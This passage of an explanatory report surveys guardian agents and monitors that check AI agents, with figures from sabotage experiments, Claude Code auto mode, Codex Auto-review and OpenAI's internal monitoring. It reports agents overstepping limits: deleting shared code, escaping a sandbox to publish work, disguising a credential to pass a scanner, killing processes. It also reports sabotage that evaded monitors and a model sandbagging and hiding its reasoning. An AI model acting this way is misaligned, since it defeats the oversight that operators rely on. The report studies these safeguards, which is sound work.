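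GPT-4o then searched for the error in three ways: reading the whole record at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly deciding which half of the record contained the error. Reading everything at once was best for naming the right agent, with 53.5% accuracy, but found the right step only about 9% of the time. Reading step by step was best for finding the step, but its 14.2% accuracy was only slightly better than the 12% or so expected from random guessing, and it named the right agent only 32% of the time. In the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell to almost zero.

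The task was easier when the answer could be less exact. On one well-developed system, reading everything at once came within five steps of the error 43% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified which of that system's agents caused the most failures. Even if a company couldn't trust the verdict on any one failure, it could use such totals to check its risk scores, for example by looking for low-scored agents that keep causing other agents to fail.

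TRAIL sets a more detailed task, in which a model has to find each error in a trace and say what kind it is. Deshpande and colleagues at the AI evaluation company Patronus AI labelled 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that searched the web or fixed software. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it got both the location and the type right for only 18% of the errors in the web traces and 5% in the software traces. It got the location right 55% of the time in the web traces and 24% in the software traces.

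Length was again a serious problem. The software traces averaged about 700,000 tokens by Gemini's count, and three of the eight models couldn't process them. Longer reasoning helped. OpenAI's o3 located 33% of the errors in the web traces at its lowest reasoning setting and 54% at its highest.

A guardian with these low scores could still catch a fraudulent payment. About 42% of the errors in TRAIL were badly formatted outputs or ignored instructions, and many of them had little effect. The models in both studies also date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones should do better. But people found the task hard too, and if experts disagree about which of several mistakes was decisive, a better model won't settle the question.

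### The results side by side

Figures marked with an asterisk aren't measured recall and can't be compared with the recall figures in the same column. The false alarm rates aren't strictly comparable either, because the harmless cases differ so much.

| Test | What was judged | Guardian or model | Harm caught | False alarms | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 569 short traces | GPT-4o | 85% | 48% | Researchers who propose no guardian |
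| Chen and colleagues | About 3,000 web traces | ShieldAgent | 91% accuracy* | 4.8% | The guardian's developers |
| *SafePred* | Steps in web traces | SafePred | 90.6% accuracy* | 4.5% | The guardian's developers |
| Yang, smaller set | 300 single actions | Rules | 94.6% | 2.3% | The guardian's developer |
| | | Model judge | 97.7% | 7.5% | |
| | | Both | 99.2% | 9.0% | |
| Yang, larger set | 630 single actions | Rules | 93.6% | 2.1% | The guardian's developer |
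| | | Model judge | 98.3% | 3.2% | |
| | | Both | 99.7% | 4.8% | |
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 failures | GPT-4o | Right agent 53.5%, right step 14.2%* | – | Researchers who propose no guardian |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 148 long traces | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Right place and kind of error 18% and 5%* | – | A company that evaluates AI systems |

The highest figures come from the developers' own tests and from tests of single actions, which are the easiest to judge. Some figures are also imprecise. For example, the 99.7% recall is based on one miss in 344 actions. Even if those actions were a random sample of the dangerous ones a company faces, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%.

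### What recorded traces can't show

Harmful cases make up about half of most of these sets. In *UniGuard*, the group on unsafe tool selection has 74 safe traces and 72 unsafe ones. Yang included extra attacks to test the rules that block them. Including so many harmful cases is a sensible way to measure recall, because a sample of ordinary use would contain hardly any. But precision figures from such a set don't apply to ordinary use.

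It also leaves too few harmless cases to measure a low false alarm rate. A guardian that raised no false alarms on 188 harmless actions could still have a true rate of 1.6%, which would mean about 16,000 false alarms a day for a company whose agents take a million actions a day. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 harmless actions with no false alarms. A company could collect that many from its own logs in a day, but someone would have to check that they were harmless.

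Most of the problems were staged. Chen and colleagues used one attack method for the agent's memory and one for web pages, so a guardian might do well by recognising those two methods. Yuan and colleagues wrote some of their records themselves, with help from ChatGPT, because agents at the time rarely caused visible harm. Deshpande and colleagues used real agent runs, but gave the coding agent extra instructions that were likely to cause mistakes. None of these sets includes an attacker who studies the guardian and changes tactics after being caught.

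A finished trace can also contain evidence that a guardian wouldn't have in ordinary use, when it has to judge an action before the action takes effect. R-Judge's records include what happened after each action, so a guardian may already have read that the agent gave a stranger access to the front door when it judges whether giving access was safe.

Tests on single actions have the opposite problem, because they give the guardian no history. AgentTrust includes a component that looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. When Yang switched the component off, the results didn't change on either test set, because neither contained any sequences. These tests therefore can't show whether the component works well.

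Speed doesn't affect the score on a recorded trace either. ShieldAgent took more than 30 seconds to judge each trace, and the model judge in AgentTrust typically took 1.3 seconds per action, compared with 2 milliseconds for the rules. In use, a payment might go through before a slow guardian finished judging it, or staff might switch the guardian off.

Finally, a recorded agent can't react to the guardian. *OSGuard* (2026) tests the same guardian on prepared actions, where only its verdict counts, and in live tasks, where a blocked agent receives an explanation and proposes another action. The new action may be safer, or it may do the same damage in a different way. Chen and colleagues also tried ShieldAgent with a live web agent and counted how often the agent followed the policy in the tasks it completed. Compliance rose from 23% to 51% on the code-hosting site GitLab and from 68% to 81%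 on a map service. ShieldAgent was 91% accurate on recorded traces, but the agent it guarded still broke the policy in about half of the GitLab tasks it completed.

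## Experiments with a guardian running alongside live agents

A guardian running alongside a working agent must judge each action before it takes effect, without knowing what the agent will do next. Its verdict then changes the rest of the run. If a guardian wrongly blocks the invoice agent's payment, the agent might try again with a fuller explanation, refer the payment to a person, or give up. The false alarm delays the payment by a few seconds in the first case and makes it late in the last. Live tests therefore measure how much harm the agents do and how much work they finish.

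### ORBIT: two guardians on the same tasks

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, compared two guardians on teams of agents that wrote software or used a web browser. Both guardians ran on GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and gave every message and tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 1. If a tool call scored 0.5 or more, the system cancelled it and told the agent. The guardians differed in what they read:

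- The *single-action monitor* read only the latest message or tool call.
- The *history guardian* also read everything the same agent had produced earlier in the run.

Hagag and colleagues call only the second one a guardian agent, although both review and block another agent's actions.

In the main test, agents running on GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, worked through 50 sets of four bugs in a shared codebase, fixing each set under three conditions. In the first, every agent was honest. In the second, one agent had secret instructions to add a security flaw while doing its normal work. In the third, two agents each made a change that was harmless alone, but the two changes together created a flaw. Other tests used harmful requests from users, and a language model judged whether the harm succeeded. In a sample of 100 runs, its judgments matched a human grader's 91% of the time.

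In the table, "harm" is the share of harmful runs that succeeded, and "work" is the share of harmless tasks the agents completed (or bugs they fixed).

| Test and agents' model | Harm: no guardian | Harm: single-action | Harm: history | Work: no guardian | Work: single-action | Work: history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by one agent, GPT-5.4 | 72% | 12% | 12% | 55.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
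| Sabotage by two agents, GPT-5.4 | 30% | 30% | 34% | Same | Same | Same |
| Harmful browser tasks, Qwen3-235B | 36% | 10% | 9% | 94.2% | 84.6% | 82.7% |
| Harmful browser tasks, GPT-5.4 | 3% | 2% | 1% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 94.2% |
| Requests for malicious code, GPT-4o | 11.2% | 0% | 0% | 48.0% | 44.0% | 34.0% |

Both guardians reduced successful sabotage by a single agent from 36 of the 50 runs to 6. Neither measurably reduced sabotage by two agents working together. But with only 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the single-action monitor's effect on joint sabotage runs from 14 percentage points less sabotage to 14 points more, so the monitor could have prevented nearly half of it. The difference between the reductions in single-agent and joint sabotage is much clearer, at 60 points with an interval of 40 to 80.

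Hagag and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that each change looked harmless on its own, and the single-action monitor blocked almost nothing in those runs. The history guardian had the same difficulty because it kept a separate history for each agent, so it never compared the two changes. A guardian that reviewed the combined code before release might do better, but ORBIT's tests didn't include one. The result supports Gartner's argument for supervision across agents by guardians that are independent of any one platform.

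### Memory, thresholds and instructions

Reading the agent's history made little difference in these tests, perhaps because the single agent's sabotage was usually visible in one edit. It didn't reduce false alarms either, as the history guardian wrongly blocked 31 actions over the 50 honest coding runs, compared with 27 for the single-action monitor.

The single-action monitor's 27 false blocks occurred in 14 of the 50 runs, or 28%. If one run in 1,000 contained sabotage, about 280 honest runs would have a false block for every sabotaged run, far too many for staff to investigate. Staff didn't have to investigate the blocks in the experiment because the blocked agents tried another approach. The share of bugs they fixed was 3.5 points lower than without a guardian, a difference that chance could easily explain. A company can therefore tolerate many more false alarms if the agent can recover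 from them without human help. A saboteur can also try again after a block, but the 12% success rate already includes any retries that worked.

Hagag and colleagues also raised the score at which the guardians blocked an action.

| Threshold | Guardian | Sabotage that succeeded | False blocks in 50 honest runs | Bugs fixed in honest runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Single-action | 12% | 27 | 52.0% |
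| 0.5 | History | 12% | 31 | 57.5% |
| 0.8 | Single-action | 20% | 10 | 58.0% |
| 0.8 | History | 24% | 5 | 55.0% |
| 0.9 | Single-action | 30% | 3 | 59.5% |
| 0.9 | History | 32% | 4 | 59.5% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the single-action monitor still cut successful sabotage by 42 points, compared with 60 at the default setting, and it made only a ninth as many false blocks. These figures, from the paper itself, don't support its claim that a higher threshold gives up most of the security gain. A company whose staff review every block might reasonably prefer the higher threshold.

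The browser tests give more reason to worry that guardians keep agents from finishing harmless tasks. With Qwen3-235B, an openly available model from Alibaba, the agents completed 49 of 52 such tasks without a guardian, 44 with the single-action monitor and 43 with the history guardian, though the sample is too small to rule out chance. The harm figures for these tests also call for some caution, because one model graded the runs without a guardian and another graded the rest.

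Hagag and colleagues found that a simpler safeguard, adding a safety warning to the Qwen agents' own instructions, worked just as well there. Harm fell from 36% to 7%, and the agents completed as many harmless tasks as before. But the same method barely helped against the sabotaging agent, which succeeded in 64% of runs instead of 72%. A warning may lead an agent to refuse a user's harmful request, but it is much less effective when the agent's own instructions call for harm.

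They also tried having a second model summarise everything the agents read from outside sources. This reduced single-agent sabotage to 48%, but the share of bugs fixed in honest runs fell by 9 percentage points, probably because the summaries left out details that the agents needed. No other safeguard in the coding test clearly reduced the amount of work completed.

Both guardians can work from specific or general instructions. Specific instructions describe signs of a particular attack, such as commands hidden in a web page or pressure from a compromised colleague. The general ones are a five-point checklist that covers attempts to override instructions, requests for sensitive data, attempts to send data out, malicious content and departures from the task. Hagag and colleagues report no comparison of the two, so their results don't show how the choice affects harm, false alarms or completed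 work. This gap is important because a company usually won't know which attack to expect. The specific instructions they published have no entry for agents that work together, which may have contributed to the failure on joint sabotage.

In another test, agents divided up software tasks among themselves. The single-action monitor was so slow that the agents got only about 40% of their turns before time ran out, and Hagag and colleagues discarded those results.

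Guardians generally do worse against an agent or outsider trying to deceive them. ORBIT's attacks followed fixed templates, which Hagag and colleagues acknowledge probably makes the safeguards look more effective than they would be against an attacker who adapts.

In ORBIT, Qwen3-235B carried out 17% of the harmful browser tasks when it worked alone and 36% when one copy of it directed several others. GPT-5.4 carried out 3% in both setups. A catalogue that scored every agent separately would not reflect the increase for Qwen, so a company should probably rescore an agent when it joins a team.

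### How much lost work a checking agent restores

A guardian can also correct mistakes instead of blocking them. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in a team unreliable and measured how much worse the team's results became. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old.

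The damage depended on how the team was organised. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams, where agents discuss the work as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent oversees others that discuss the work. Huang and colleagues suggest that the higher-level agent can recover from one agent's error because it receives several answers to the same problem. But they tested only two systems of each kind, and their paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams (9.2% and 12.1%) without explaining the difference.

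The researchers then added an "inspector", an extra agent that intercepts every message between the others, looks for errors and corrects them. As an alternative, they told the existing agents to challenge one another's work. The table gives the share of programming problems that a linear team of three agents solved.

| Checking method | No errors added | Coder instructed to make errors | Errors inserted into the coder's messages |
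|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Agents challenge one another | 74.6% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| Inspector | 76.4% | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 76.8% | 75.0% | 73.8% |

In the second column, the faulty coder lowered the team's score by 32.9 points, and the inspector restored 31.1 of them, or about 95%. When the errors were inserted directly, the inspector restored about 76% of the loss. Telling the agents to challenge one another restored 83% with the faulty coder and 88% with the inserted errors, without adding an agent. The paper's headline figure of 96.4% is for both methods together, and it measures restored performance, not the share of errors that the inspector caught.

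The inspector also did no visible harm when nobody had added errors. The team solved 76.4% of the problems with it and 76.2% without it. The inspector may still have introduced some mistakes and fixed about as many others.

Huang and colleagues report that the checks also helped a flat team. They didn't test the checks on hierarchical teams, which had lost the least performance without them. A company that already has a supervising agent comparing several answers may therefore gain much less from an inspector.

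The experiment favoured the inspector in other ways. By default, the inserted errors affected every message from the faulty agent and about a fifth of the lines in each. An inspector in everyday use would read mostly correct messages and have many more chances to change something that was already right. Programming problems also have answers that a computer can test, whereas an inspector reading an invoice might have no way to verify new bank details.

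Unexpectedly, adding errors sometimes improved a team's results. In one case, an obvious inserted mistake led a second agent to ask for a correction, and the first agent also fixed an older error. A false alarm could presumably have the same benefit if it makes an agent recheck its work.

Huang and colleagues also found that errors did somewhat more damage when they came from an agent that assigns work. In one software team, the score fell to 22.0% with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty coder. A second team had a similar gap. These small differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that an agent with no dangerous tools may still deserve close supervision if other agents follow its instructions.

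### Is a model too lenient with its own work?

The cheapest option is to use the agent as its own guardian. After the invoice agent queues a payment, the company could ask it in the same conversation whether the payment was safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge their own actions fairly in this situation.

Researchers asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate code changes and other actions. Sometimes a model rated an action it had just taken, either in the same reply or in answer to a follow-up question. Sometimes it rated the same action after a user presented it in a new conversation. Because the action was identical, any consistent difference in the ratings had to come from how the model encountered it.

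In a new conversation, when given one piece of code that passed its tests and one that failed, the judge would rate the passing code higher 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own code in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. The ratings rose most for incorrect code, which is where a guardian most needs to be strict.

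Some effects were larger. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve their own code after it had followed malicious instructions planted by an outsider. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked them itself. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Telling the model who had written the code made little difference. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the code to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Giving the model more time to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias. The bias arose mainly when the action appeared in the conversation as something the model had already done.

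The remedy is therefore to copy the action and its trace into a new conversation and ask for a verdict there. This takes more compute than a follow-up question, because the model has to process the trace again. Khullar and colleagues tested mostly short, simple tasks, so the bias could be larger or smaller after hours of work.

Tests on recorded traces could easily miss this bias. When a model rated another model's code that was presented as its own, the bias often disappeared, and the model again separated good code from bad 99% of the time. A vendor that tested its guardian only on other agents' records could therefore overestimate how well the guardian would check actions taken by the model it runs on.

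It's less clear whether models favour their own work when they judge it in a new conversation. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that eight of 20 models favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no meaningful bias either way. On the paper's scale, where 0 means no bias, the results ranged from 0.31 in the model's own favour to 0.23 against it. A company would therefore have to test whether the model it plans to use favours its own work.

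Models may favour their own text because they find it most predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this explanation by comparing outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable outputs, the bias was 1.48 for coding but only 1.03 for health questions, on a scale where 1 means no self-preference. For coding, it was 1.88 when the judge recognised its own output, so predictability doesn't seem to fully explain the bias.

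The main objection is that many studies mistake a judge's uncertainty for favouritism towards its own answers. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is correct will often choose the wrong one, which will sometimes be its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies with a control group that allowed for this. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. Half of the results lost statistical significance, though some evidence of bias remained.

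A strong model may also rank its own answers higher simply because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, allows for this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank other models give it. The model's ranking counts as evidence of bias only if it is higher than that average. This depends on the other models being reliable judges, and they may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer.

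These objections are weaker against Khullar and colleagues' tests, in which the same model rated the same action and only the action's place in the conversation changed. The evidence for using a fresh conversation is therefore stronger than the evidence for buying a guardian from a different developer. Buying from a different developer may still be worthwhile, since models from the same developer tend to make similar mistakes.

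### How many actions a control checks

In the experiments with ORBIT and the inspector, the researchers connected the guardian to the agents' messages or tool calls. Coverage may be much lower in a company, and the 70% in the earlier estimate was invented. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a way to measure which actions a control checks.

They first identified 15 routes by which an agent's decision can become an action, such as a tool call sent over a network. They then worked out how many of these routes a control would check if it were placed at each of several positions. The deepest position is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' access to files and networks.

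| Position of the control | Routes it checks | Routes that depend on the set-up | Routes blocked by other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for network tool calls | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| The same, with other network traffic restricted | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| The same, with local tools also behind the gateway | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Inside the agent's software, with or without a gateway | 5 | 1 | 0 |
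| Operating system kernel | 13 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified are in the positions with narrower coverage, and gateways are the largest group. Adding a gateway to a control inside the agent's software gives more information about some tool calls but doesn't cover any more routes.

The experiment tested these predictions with a script of 15 actions, seven of which were tool calls. The script replaced the language model, so every run contained the same actions. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and guardscope compared this record with the control's log. Before each run, guardscope checked that the control was working by attempting an action that the control was supposed to refuse.

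The tests used two agent programs, Pi and OpenClaw, and several real controls, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The controls inside Pi checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, which works in the kernel, checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. Each checked seven of the 15 actions (47%), and together they would have checked 14. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different levels but didn't test this pair together.

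A control in the kernel could in principle have checked all 15 actions, but ActPlane's result was well below that. It monitors only some kinds of activity, and it failed to start on two of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues name. A company should therefore measure what its installed product covers instead of relying on what a control in the same position could cover in theory.

The script gave each action equal weight, so the 47% doesn't estimate coverage in a typical company. A control inside an agent's software could check almost everything an invoice agent does if that agent works almost entirely through tool calls, but it would miss more with a coding agent that acts in many other ways. The script also covered only four of the 15 routes, so the figures for the other 11 are predictions. The list of routes may be incomplete, since Toyoda and colleagues compiled it with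 help from two AI models.

"Checked" means only that the action passed through the control, which may still have made the wrong decision. ActPlane could at most identify the program, file or network address involved. It couldn't read the invoice or trace the action to a specific tool call, so it would have little basis for distinguishing a fraudulent payment from a genuine one.

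## Results reported from guardians in everyday use

In everyday use, actions don't come labelled as harmful or safe. Someone can check whether a blocked action should have been blocked, but a harmful action that the guardian allows looks like any other allowed action until something else reveals the harm. Operators can therefore estimate false alarms from ordinary traffic, but to estimate recall (the share of harmful actions the guardian catches), they need harmful actions that someone happened to notice, or artificial ones. Nearly all the figures below come from the operators themselves.

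### Claude Code's auto mode

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, hands most of these decisions to a model judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents the company wanted to prevent. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" because the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

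Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

- Tier 1: a fixed list allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading files. The user's own narrow rules also apply here.
- Tier 2: edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
- Tier 3: the judge, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

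The judge first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same evidence and reasons at length before deciding. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so neither the agent's arguments nor text on a malicious web page can persuade it to approve something. But this also means it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

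| Test set | Cases | Measure | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The selection of cases is a bigger concern. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set can't include harmful actions that nobody noticed. If such actions are also harder for the judge to recognise, its real miss rate is higher.

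In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared history of the code. The request is related to the overwrite but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the judge's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

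The false alarm rate is about 40 blocked calls in 10,000. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the calls were harmless, so a few of the 40 may have been correct blocks. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide, or the program stops if the agent is running unattended. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a possible "small impact" on delay and gives no measurement.

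Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran an independent test on much harder cases. They used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk were not. These requests led to 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the ones it should have blocked. More than a third of the 253 were edits inside the project folder, which the judge never checks. Among the 160 actions it did check, the judge missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

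The miss rate was highest on clean-up tasks, at 92.9%. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents instead edited the files that record a system's state. These edits had much the same effect and bypassed the judge. Version control may not be enough protection, because such an edit could affect a live system before anyone reviews it.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to different workloads. The 17% comes from the 52 selected cases, though they describe it as a result from production traffic. Neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use, which nobody has measured.

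### How much people catch

The alternative to auto mode is to have a person review each request, and people approve nearly all of them. The engineering post reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Because most requests are harmless, these rates don't show how many dangerous ones people miss. A careful reader could approve 93% of requests and miss no dangerous ones, but someone who approved the same share without reading them would miss about 93% of the dangerous ones. Users do seem to read some things carefully, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

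Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would stop dangerous requests. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Testers became less careful during a session, stopping about 17% of the commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

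Adding human review to auto mode would have stopped very few additional commands. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs. An engineer about to change a live payment system would probably read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

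The testers' commands were also unusually easy to judge. Auto mode caught 89% of these clearly dangerous commands and 83% of the real overeager actions, but only about 30% of the ambiguous ones that Ji and colleagues tested. A company whose staff give vague instructions can therefore expect lower recall than the headline figure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that used manual approval with ones that used auto mode, all from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manual approval sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

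This comparison has realistic data but weaker controls. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the harmful share in that mode would look smaller even if auto mode prevented nothing. A person could test both this explanation and the model's grades by labelling a random sample of the sessions without knowing the mode.

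Many users had already stopped reviewing actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written at least one rule to allow shell commands automatically. A judge that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement for these users, but Anthropic concedes that it may be worse for people who read every command than reviewing the commands themselves.

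In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its paid plans. It had also paid Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test it by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the judge. Part of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, so the gain didn't come only from familiar examples.

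In another commissioned test, Trajectory Labs tried to trick three Claude models with instructions hidden in web pages and tool results. None of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded with the checks off, or about two in 2,160 if each model faced all 720. The models resisted these attacks well even without the checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Willison (2026), an independent developer, would "like to see more independent confirmation" before concluding that Anthropic has solved the problem.

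### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar guardian called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can edit certain files and run local commands. When it requests an action outside those limits, a separate agent reads the request and approves or denies it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates Auto-review's use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and Auto-review examined the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. Codex found a safer method after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

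The false alarm figure comes from requests that users had already approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them and denied the other 0.9%. Counting every denial as a mistake assumes that the users were right. But if people approve requests as carelessly as Anthropic's experiment suggests, some denials may have been correct.

The recall figures come from synthetic cases, because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of attack through hidden instructions. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious, and researchers often agreed with the decision to allow those actions.

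Auto-review does not detect harm that an agent does inside its sandbox. Testers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent deliberately hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless. In the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

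OpenAI also has an automated reviewer that reads finished code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as one monitor among several. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5-Codex* (2025) reports that the reviewer checked more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, and that OpenAI's own developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The percentage is a rough substitute for precision, since a developer may ignore a correct comment or follow a bad one, and it doesn't account for flaws the reviewer missed.

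### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI separately monitors the agents it uses for research. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave the model to a limited group of staff, found that it misbehaved in ways earlier tests hadn't revealed, and paused access.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat service. Instead, it followed the contest's rules, which were to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the work. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already copied the method.

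In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model disguised the credential and tried again, describing in its reasoning what it was doing. Each step could look acceptable to a control that checked them separately, so OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the model continue.

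To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one miss, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out, so it did no damage, but it could have destroyed a lot of work if it had succeeded. A severity rating based on what the model attempted might have been higher.

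OpenAI had observed no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but OpenAI relies partly on the monitor to detect evasion, so it might not have noticed evasion that the monitor missed. OpenAI also doesn't say whether a monitor or an employee first noticed the earlier incidents, which would help show how much the monitoring adds.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the internal use of advanced models and on major training runs, and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI extended the monitoring after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

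In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

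At those speeds, an agent could keep working for an hour after the system first noticed a problem. The 30-minute alert time is a target, not a measured delay. The monitoring also takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and extended monitoring to all outside use of the model that involves tools. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

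When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. It stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade detection, but *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes Astra's system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, as finding that monitorability also declined in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the decline as "substantial".

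The model's design may contribute. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), part of Astra repeats its internal calculations before it produces text. This saves computing power but leaves some of the reasoning unwritten, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought can't examine it.

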